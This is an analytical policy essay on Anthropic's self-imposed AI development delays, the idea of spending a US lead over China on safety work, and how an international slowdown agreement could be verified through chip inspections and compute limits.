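Häggström is much harsher. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model it could no longer stop, and that nothing useful happens during any of the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 days. That is three times Lifland's four weeks, but Häggström considers it a pitiful offer from someone who could abandon the project altogether. They disagree less about the arithmetic than about the baseline, since Häggström compares the rule with stopping, while Lifland compares it with having no rule.

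### Do these steps contradict his claim about slowing alone?

In January Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially, because others would carry on. Ten months later his own company slowed down while others did not. This doesn't directly contradict his argument, since a delay of a few weeks is not a substantial slowdown of the field, but it shows that the argument depends on the size of the delay. A leading company can tolerate some delay, and it would be useful to know how much.

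On the worst-case figures in the table, a company on a six-month cycle that waited 14 days each time would finish its second new model four weeks late. With a 60-day wait it would be four months late, which could wipe out a lead of "a few months" in about a year. That gives Amodei a defensible reason to adopt the short wait alone and ask for a law requiring the longer one. The Straits Times offered a less flattering explanation, that the difference between 14 and 60 days reflects pressure from investors to keep up. The two explanations are hard to separate, because investors want Anthropic to keep up for much the same reason that Amodei does.

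The worst-case numbers apply if older models contribute nothing during the wait. Counting their help at least halves the loss at today's pace, so Anthropic could probably wait a month per generation and lose about as much as it seems willing to lose for 14 days. Amodei is open to a longer wait, which suggests that he does not regard two weeks as the limit either.

Anthropic will find it harder to be the only company keeping the rule as research speeds up. With a new generation every two months, six 14-day waits would put Anthropic up to twelve weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. The rule therefore sets Anthropic back most when the danger is greatest, which is also when the temptation to drop it will be strongest. Competitors' research is speeding up too. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's announcement,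 and also notes that Anthropic had recently declared that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Häggström rejects the whole calculation. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. His argument is persuasive if Anthropic's own models are the main danger. If OpenAI or Google would build an equally dangerous model a few weeks later, a halt by Anthropic would delay the danger by only those weeks, and Häggström would have to show that Anthropic's example would lead governments or rivals to do more.

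### The company's financial interest

Anthropic has strong reasons to keep any slowdown small. It commits money to chips and data centres because it expects better models to bring in more revenue, and it owes that money even if its next model is late. A delay in pre-training is easier to bear than a delay in sales, because the company can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments. Since the stock-market listing in November, Amodei also has to justify delays to public shareholders.

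Those shareholders did not seem to mind this one. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, to $98.85. Sceptics can take the rise as a sign that the announcement was good publicity, but it would also make sense if investors thought that six weeks would cost little and that tighter security would protect the company from theft, accidents and regulators. One morning's trading cannot show which explanation is right, particularly as Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The company has not confirmed the rumours.

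Still, the rise in share price weakens one argument for Amodei's sincerity, which is that delaying the model was a sacrifice. Investors did not treat the delay as much of a sacrifice. The rise also weakens his case against slowing down alone, since a company whose shares go up when it delays a model has some room to delay the next one for longer.

The blogger Rod Trent regards such warnings as part of the company's marketing. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), he writes that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning that it protects the leading companies from competition. That could be true of expensive rules that small competitors also had to follow. But it poorly describes the 14-day wait and the training delay, which restrict only Anthropic and give its rivals time to catch up.

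Dave Karpf's objection that executives should not decide the pace of AI development does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Anthropic chose the six weeks and the 14 days, wrote the definitions and will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to resume. It could reverse any of these decisions. In February it gave up its earlier promise to pause alone, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Amodei partly agrees with Karpf, since he wants the government to impose a longer wait, but they disagree about how far to trust the company until the government does so.

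### Critics who left, and critics who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety a few days before the September essay. He said that the people building these systems earnestly believe that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Trent, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

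On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some accuse it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

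Coxon resigned over the same fear that the company warns about, which makes it harder to believe that its warnings are only marketing. His resignation also makes the November steps look small. If the people building these systems think there is at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a decade, a delay of only six weeks needs a strong justification. Hubinger's reply shows that two people can broadly agree on the danger but disagree on what to do about it. Those who stay generally need to believe that Anthropic makes things better by taking part, which is the race-to-the-top argument.

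Mowshowitz does not think it does, on balance. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders do not see. His main complaint is that even the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is "woefully inadequate", so a somewhat more careful race does not satisfy him. In his view, the November steps could be sincere and involve sacrifice, yet still fall far short of what the situation requires.

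### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and lost ground for its principles. In the November essay, he cites the pause in releases and the limit on his own staff's use of a new model, which he calls "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Such delays hold back revenue from the new model and slow the engineers who have to use an older one. In the spring, Anthropic's product teams also stopped developing most new features while their engineers worked on security.

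These examples vary in how much they prove. A company with weak filters risks lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, so it might hold back a model for purely commercial reasons. The summer pause followed incidents that had already become public. Anthropic had more freedom in deciding on the training delay, which by Amodei's account was not a response to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

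The transfer of staff may be the most convincing step. Experienced capabilities researchers are scarce, so a company that moves more than 100 people, including senior leaders, for an indefinite period gives up some of its ability to build the next model. The transfer is also fairly easy to verify, because METR's evaluators work in the same offices and can talk to employees. In a few months, they could report how many of those people were still working on safety.

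## Using a lead over China to gain time for safety

Anthropic's six-week delay used up some of its lead over other American companies. Amodei thinks the United States could likewise build up a lead over China and then give up part of it to gain time for safety work. This is how he reconciles his wish for slower progress with his support for export controls.

### Two years ahead, six months spent

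Amodei explained the idea in February 2025 to Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Opponents of American AI laws were arguing that if the United States slowed down, China would jump ahead. Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct". He said that if the two countries were level, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. The United States would have to worry that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it.

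A lead would ease this dilemma. Amodei imagined a United States that was two years ahead and spent six months making its systems safe. It would still be 18 months ahead.

A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival, and Amodei expected the United States to do some of both. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, while export controls can widen the gap without reducing that time. He offered this as his best guess and admitted that it "may be futile".

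He also said that a lead of more than two years was not feasible, so using a lead could gain at most two years for safety. In the long run he wanted some form of international governance, and he hoped the United States would negotiate it from a position of strength. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said. For example, Chinese scientists could rent American models to develop drugs, while the companies blocked requests for help with weapons.

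### How much delay a lead can pay for

If the United States is *L* months ahead of China and wants to stay at least *m* months ahead, it can delay by up to *L* − *m* months. In Amodei's example, *L* is 24 and the delay is 6, so *m* is 18. The table shows the maximum delay for other leads and margins.

| Lead | No margin | 3-month margin | 6-month margin | 18-month margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 21 months | 18 months | 6 months |
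| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | None |
| 9 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | None | None |

With an 18-month margin, the United States could slow down only if its lead were longer than 18 months. Amodei set a looser limit in September 2026. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), his September essay allows democracies to slow down by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a margin of zero. They could then slow down with a much smaller lead, but would have no room for error in measuring it.

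Lifland estimated that the waiting period Amodei proposed in November would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. By that estimate, a nine-month lead over China would leave a margin of at least four months, and a six-month lead would leave one to two and a half months.

The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September is much harder to gain. Even one year would require a lead of at least 12 months and would use up all 12. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, points out that the American lead is "nowhere near that long" and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

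A country can also spread a delay out. Halting for six months delays progress as much as working at three-quarters speed for two years. The slower pace suits Amodei's argument better, because researchers would have new models to study throughout.

All these figures assume that China keeps up its present speed while the United States slows. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant measure is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. Lifland and colleagues likewise expect slower American progress to slow China.

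If China moved at a fraction *s* of its usual speed during an American delay, the United States could delay for up to (*L* − *m*) / *s*. With a nine-month lead and a three-month margin, that would be six months if *s* was 1, eight months if it was 0.75, and a year if it was 0.5. Nobody knows what *s* would be. It might stay close to 1 at first, since Chinese developers could go on copying existing American models. Stopping that copying would therefore allow a longer delay.

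### How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates of the American lead range from a few months to nine. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put it at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China was catching up. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

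*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, measures the gap in performance instead of time. It put the gap in October at about 3%, the smallest on record. This could be consistent with any of the other estimates, since a 3% gap equals three months if the best score rises by 1% a month, but nine months if it rises by a third of a percent a month.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. He considers this America's real advantage, more important than its lead of a few months in research.

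More chips let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though doubling the chips does not double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. That is roughly the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, an American company that used only twice as much computing power for research as its Chinese counterpart would still do research about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest of its computing power for safety and security while its lead grew.

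That is encouraging for supporters of pacing, but it is hard to reconcile with how small the lead is. A country whose companies do research nearly twice as fast should be increasing its lead, but the gap was reportedly narrowing in July. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers do not have to repeat all the research themselves.

Parrack also doubts that pacing would delay development as much as it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. If a steadier pace prevented some of these setbacks, the net delay would be shorter than the planned delay.

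### How chip sales, copying and theft shrink it

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander counts a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a nine-to-one advantage would give a lead of 11 to 23 months, which is longer than any of the recent estimates of the actual lead.

Anthropic blames most of the difference on evasion and copying. In its 2028 paper, it describes three ways in which Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips:

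- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Renting chips abroad.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. This is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them.
- **Distillation.** Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

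Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, because distilled models compete with its products. Alexander's conversion may also be too generous, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have world-class talent. Even so, all three practices would leave less time for a slowdown.

Legal chip sales could reduce the American lead much further. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander as estimating that export policy could reduce the American advantage from 30 times China's computing power to 1.7 times. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead from 18 to 35 months to about three to five and a half. Keeping a three-month margin would then leave at most two and a half months for a delay. Chip policy therefore affects how long a delay is possible far more than anything Anthropic has done by itself.

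Theft could suddenly erase a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the research behind it. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that running a stolen model would be fairly easy but using it to develop the next one would be much harder, so a thief would catch up but might fall behind again. He thought companies could keep their best models safe from foreign governments for two years, but only with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves.

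Part of any delay would therefore have to be used to protect the rest of the lead, as Anthropic planned to do with part of its six weeks.

### What he has asked governments to do

Amodei has responded to these threats to the lead with requests to Washington. In January 2025 he published the essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports his view that China's access to chips would determine whether the world had one leading AI power or two. A few days later he told ChinaTalk that the United States should also ban sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip still legal to export. He accepted that smugglers would get tens of thousands of chips into China, but thought controls could stop them from getting a million in.

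Anthropic also wanted the United States to speed up. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that in March 2025 the company asked the White House for tighter chip controls and faster construction of energy infrastructure. In June, co-founder Jack Clark asked Congress to strengthen the existing chip controls, which he called "deeply consequential," and to extend them to the weights of certain models (Clark, 2025).

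The government then moved in the opposite direction when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). At Davos in January 2026, Amodei argued that he and Hassabis could agree to slow down if China did not have those chips. He also compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)).

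Supporters of the chip sales argued that selling to China would make it dependent on American suppliers. According to Analytics India Magazine, Amodei replied that this approach might make sense for telecoms equipment, but that AI is too powerful for it. Dependence would also give the United States less control than it might seem, because a buyer can keep training new models on chips it already owns.

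In its 2028 paper, Anthropic asked for more enforcement against smuggling, limits on remote access to chips, tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal. Amodei repeated much of this in September. He wanted Washington to block Chinese purchases of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, and to act on remote access as well (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He had been less worried about remote access in 2025, when he pointed out that the United States could cut it off instantly.

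He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In November he backed three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH (part of the annual defence bill), AI Overwatch and Chip Security. MATCH aims to align allied countries' limits on chip-making equipment with America's. AI Overwatch would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and Chip Security would require exported chips to report their location.

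### Could controls help China's chip industry?

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has a strong reason to buy Chinese ones. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, makes a related argument in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He warns that strict controls encourage other countries to develop alternatives and deprive American companies of revenue for research. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among other technologies. He was writing about American controls on Anthropic's models, but he makes the same point about semiconductors.

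Reinsch does not think loose controls work either, because advanced products leak to rivals. He compares the problem to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and he prefers running faster. Amodei described the same choice to ChinaTalk, but speeding up development is a poor option for someone who wants to gain time for safety.

Some evidence suggests that China is developing alternatives. Brussels Report cites a Reuters investigation from December 2025, which found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of a machine for making the most advanced chips, but a prototype is a long way from mass production. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also points out that China's largest chip programmes began before the controls, so China was trying to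 become self-sufficient anyway.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he called that period "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical years for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. His reasoning depends on that forecast. If powerful AI instead arrives in the late 2030s, export controls may have helped create a stronger competitor by then.

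Amodei's slowdown would have little effect on this, since a lead allows for two years at most. The objection is more serious for people who think safety needs a decade, because a slowdown that long would give China enough time to build the industry that the controls were supposed to hold back.

### The security dilemma

When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in response, which can leave everyone in more danger. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. A lead in AI could have the same effect, because an 18-month American lead would put China 18 months behind. If both governments insist on a safe lead, at least one will always be trying to catch up.

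Bauschard warns that a lead Americans see as a cushion could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what Beijing might do if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. The possibilities included moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American AI effort. China would have most reason to act before the lead became permanent, which is also when the United States would be planning to use it to gain time for safety.

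Amodei's language may add to the danger. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". It cites a study that found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against shared threats, though the study did not cover political leaders. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, and China's commerce ministry has made a similar complaint.

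Some Chinese researchers do feel trapped in a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match his own work within a year but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway. This reasoning is very close to Amodei's. Liu especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one person's view, and he feels pressure from competitors in general, so the post does not show that export controls are driving him.

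Amodei's main reply is that a close race would be worse. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that companies with a rival just behind them would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would be afraid to regulate. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the American lead is large. That is doubtful, because a country far behind gains more than the leader does by racing on while the other waits.

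Lifland proposes a different order of events, which would reduce the problem. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei wants to talk to China while "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November. Lifland's plan gives China more reason to believe that America wants a slowdown for everyone, but it uses up some of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree.

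### What the lead is a lead in

Amodei says a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts this without showing how it would happen. A country can be ahead in chatbots and behind in robotics, and one with a better model still has to mine minerals, build factories and move drones to a battlefield. To judge whether a lead is dangerous, Bauschard wants to know which capability it gives, whether the other side can defend against it and how long it will last.

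Anthropic accepts part of this. Its 2028 paper says a country could make up for weaker models by using them more widely in its economy and security services. The paper also gives one fairly specific example of a dangerous lead. Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable.

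That meets Bauschard's test in the case of cyberattacks, because new software can be put to use within weeks. It gives much weaker support to the claim about military domination, because weapons take years to build in large numbers and a nine-month lead might end before they were ready.

Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI could escape human control but assumes that China's government would control its own systems well enough to conquer others with them. Amodei does warn, though, that Chinese projects would carry alignment risks.

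If Bauschard is right that small leads are rarely decisive, the United States can accept a smaller margin and delay longer. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view of Amodei's plan. Someone who thinks every month of the lead is vital cannot support giving any of it up for safety, however large the lead becomes.

### Would anyone spend it?

A government that has gained a two-year lead may decide to keep all of it. Military planners could always find a use for a larger margin, and if the margin *m* grows as fast as the lead *L*, the delay available for safety work stays at zero.

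Anthropic's policy documents give some grounds for this worry. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, recommended to the Senate that America maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra 2025). In the better of the two futures in Anthropic's 2028 paper, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is still growing. The paper says this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, but it does not propose that American developers use any of that time to delay a model. Someone who read only these documents would think Anthropic wanted the lead for its own sake.

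By the autumn Amodei was asking for part of the lead over China to be used for safety, through limits on progress in democracies and then the legal waiting period. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argued in November that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic's own delays show some willingness to act on this, although they reduced the company's lead over American rivals more than the country's lead over China.

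Using the national lead to gain time for safety requires a law that slows every American developer. Congress could pass the three bills on chips, which appeal to anyone who wants to beat China, and never pass the waiting period. The lead would then grow without giving safety researchers any more time. A law could prevent this by tying the waiting period to the lead, for instance by lengthening it as the lead grew, but a government agency would first have to decide how to measure the lead.

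## His doubts about a verifiable agreement with China

Amodei thinks a lead over China could provide at most two years for safety, and current estimates of the lead allow far less. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down as well. In February 2026, Amodei reportedly told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was open to a mutual slowdown of about five years if both sides could verify it.

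Amodei thinks a verifiable agreement with China is unlikely, and he often treats three separate doubts as one: that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and then cheat, and that the United States would not notice the cheating. Each has a different remedy. China might sign if the terms were better, and it might comply if it feared the penalty for cheating, but only better inspections would help with undetected cheating.

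### Refusing, cheating and hiding it

Amodei raised the problems of cheating and detection in June 2026, when ABC News asked him about Anthropic's recent post on a possible pause. *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) quotes his reply that "we should be willing to at least try". Amodei said that all the relevant developers, "including geopolitical adversaries", would have to agree and that their agreement would have to be verifiable. He also said, "I don't trust China at all."

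To explain his distrust, Amodei asked people to imagine that China had built Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws. He said China would have used it to attack the United States and to help Russia in Ukraine. This is a guess about how China would use a powerful model, and it is little evidence of whether China would break an agreement monitored by inspectors.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says Anthropic's June post cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to argue that AI agreements could be verifiable too. The United States did not trust the Soviet Union either when the two signed the treaty. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country let the other's inspectors visit its bases and keep a permanent team outside one of its missile factories.

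The treaty's end is less encouraging, because it shows that detecting a violation is of limited use if the other side does not fear the consequences. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Years of complaints did not settle the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how the penalty compares with the gain. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *P* if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *d*. It can expect to gain from cheating if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dP*, so it does better by keeping its word if *d* is above *G* / (*G* + *P*). If the penalty is three times the gain, the chance of detection must be above 25%. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be above 90%.

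Amodei believes a lead in AI could let one country dominate the rest. On that view *G* is enormous and few penalties could match it, so he needs stricter inspections than many other people would. Someone who thinks small leads rarely decide anything could accept much looser inspections.

Inspectors also need enough time to find a secret project. If they had a 20% chance of noticing it each month, they would have a 49% chance of noticing it within three months, 74% within six months and 93% within a year. That may be good enough while a new generation of models takes many months to build. If recursive self-improvement cut that time to a few weeks, the inspectors would probably be too late.

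Amodei's other worry is that China will not slow down at all. He told CBS News on 13 September that this was the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In the September essay, Amodei asks democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously "the challenges of verifying compliance". He doesn't say they must solve those challenges before trying.

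The United States might also refuse an agreement. The Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that, the day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official would have reason to doubt that an American government with that view would keep its side of a deal.

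### What inspectors could count

An agreement on frontier AI would be easiest to verify through hardware. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips. Inspectors could begin with factory records, give each chip an identity and a declared location, and visit data centres to check that the chips are there.

They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2% of the chips on a list were missing, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, since the chance of all 150 being present is 0.98^150, or about 0.05.

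But random checks cannot find chips that were never on the list, and the known smuggling cases are large enough for this to matter. If each chip costs roughly $40,000, including its share of the server, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would hold about 60,000 chips. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that make China's own AI chips, because otherwise China could leave some of those chips off the list.

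Unlisted chips still need electricity. A modern AI chip, with its cooling and networking, draws about as much power as an average American home, so 60,000 of them at one site would need as much power as a small city. Satellites can spot that site's substations and cooling equipment. A government could spread the chips over dozens of ordinary-looking sites, but the chips would then work together less efficiently.

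Inspectors who find a data centre still do not know what its chips are doing, because the same machines can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. To check a training run, they could require the developer to save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used. They could then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training and see whether they got the same result. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but the groups could not combine for a large training run.

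Current training methods make an agreement harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, a model makes vast numbers of attempts at practice tasks, which from outside looks much like answering customers. The saved copies of the model are also what a spy would want. Both countries would have to trust the computers that did the checking, and neither could be allowed to take the models away.

Inspections would have to apply in both countries. Fudan's analysts point out that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. They conclude that leading AI research is moving into places that outsiders cannot see. The agreements cover the use of AI, so they are weak evidence about where companies train it. But American generals would probably dislike Chinese inspectors in data centres that do military work as much as Chinese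 generals would dislike American ones.

### Why research is harder to watch than hardware

A new training method may consist of a few pages of mathematics and some code. Researchers can test it on a small number of chips and explain it to colleagues in conversation, so satellites will not detect this work.

Analysts at Fudan University cite the difficulty of verification as one of their main objections to a global pause. They write that developers can train models covertly in private data centres and that outsiders struggle to detect new algorithms. A company could announce a slowdown and keep improving its models internally. The analysts mention verification work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at the AI Verify Foundation, but find no agreed standards and no independent body to apply them.

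They add that the technology would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. That objection seems right for an agreement based on particular models or test scores, but limits on chips and computing power would become outdated more slowly.

Their point about the number of developers is weaker. They argue that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI, whereas nuclear technology needs expensive facilities in a few countries. But frontier training also needs expensive facilities that few organisations can afford. Small groups would matter later, once better methods had made it cheap enough for them to build models as capable as earlier frontier models. An agreement could therefore leave most of them out at first, but would eventually have to cover them.

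### The most detailed draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people, has made the most detailed case that an agreement could work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

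The draft limits the number of elementary calculations, or operations, that a developer may use to train a model:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could verify its use.

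The upper limit is strict. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit.

The limit on cluster size complements the limit on training. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small undeclared cluster is not much of a threat at first. But 60,000 such chips, roughly the number in the smuggling case, would reach the limit in half a day. Inspectors at a large data centre would therefore have to know almost continuously what the chips were doing.

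Better methods would gradually undermine a fixed limit. In 2025 Amodei estimated that such improvements cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year. The table shows what would happen during a five-year agreement if that rate continued.

| Years after signing | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
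|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²² | 4 months |
| 5 | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 days |

After five years, a legal training run could produce a model that would take about a thousand times as much computing power to train today. If the governments lowered the limit to prevent this, a cluster too small to declare could break it in two days. The fourfold figure comes from years in which companies ran ever larger experiments, and research would probably slow down without those experiments. Even at half that rate of improvement, a limit on hardware alone would be much weaker by the end of a five-year slowdown.

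Scher and his co-authors therefore want to ban some research as well. Their treaty would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as finding ways to train a large model on scattered chips. Governments would enforce the ban through national laws, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that advances in AI or in development methods could make it less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The treaty has other large drawbacks. People could keep using current AI applications, but they would have to wait for any benefits of more capable models, including the medical advances Amodei hopes for. Scientists could also face prosecution for publishing an idea.

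The draft is a strong reply to the claim that nobody could verify any agreement, but a weaker one to Amodei, because it describes a halt and he wants development to continue more slowly. Any large training run would violate a halt, whereas under pacing, inspectors would have to decide which large runs were allowed, and perhaps whether the developer had done enough safety work first. A global pause, which he has said is worth trying for, would therefore be easier to verify than the pacing he prefers.

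### Watching how companies use their chips

Newer work suggests a partial solution to the research problem. Most new methods depend on many experiments, which need chips. Lifland's 2026 paper on verified compute allocation disclosures and Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capabilities research both focus on how a company divides its computing power. A cap would limit how many ideas a company could test, though people could still come up with good ones.

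An auditor would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research and from serving customers, which is difficult even at a cooperative company. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help. In the September essay, he compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and calls their access the key to verifying any commitment on pacing.

Bank supervisors answer to a government that can punish the bank, but an international inspector would report at least partly to a rival government. Companies would want to hide a lot from that inspector. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Chinese inspectors would need much of the same evidence to be sure that Anthropic had slowed down.

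One way around this is to let inspectors see sensitive material but report only whether a company has kept to the limits. Both governments would still have to believe the report. They might if it came from a joint team of experts from both countries, since a Chinese inspector would have no reason to hide an American company's violations.

### What Chinese officials and newspapers said

News reports in September 2026 mixed up several Chinese statements, only some of which were about Amodei.

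| Date (2026) | Who spoke | Subject | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV | Planned AI talks with the United States | American companies must follow the same rules |
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | American accusations of distillation | The United States wants "technological hegemony" |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesperson | Amodei's September essay | Countries should work together on AI |
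| Reported 14 September | Global Times, in an editorial | Amodei's September essay | It is a "Cold War playbook" |

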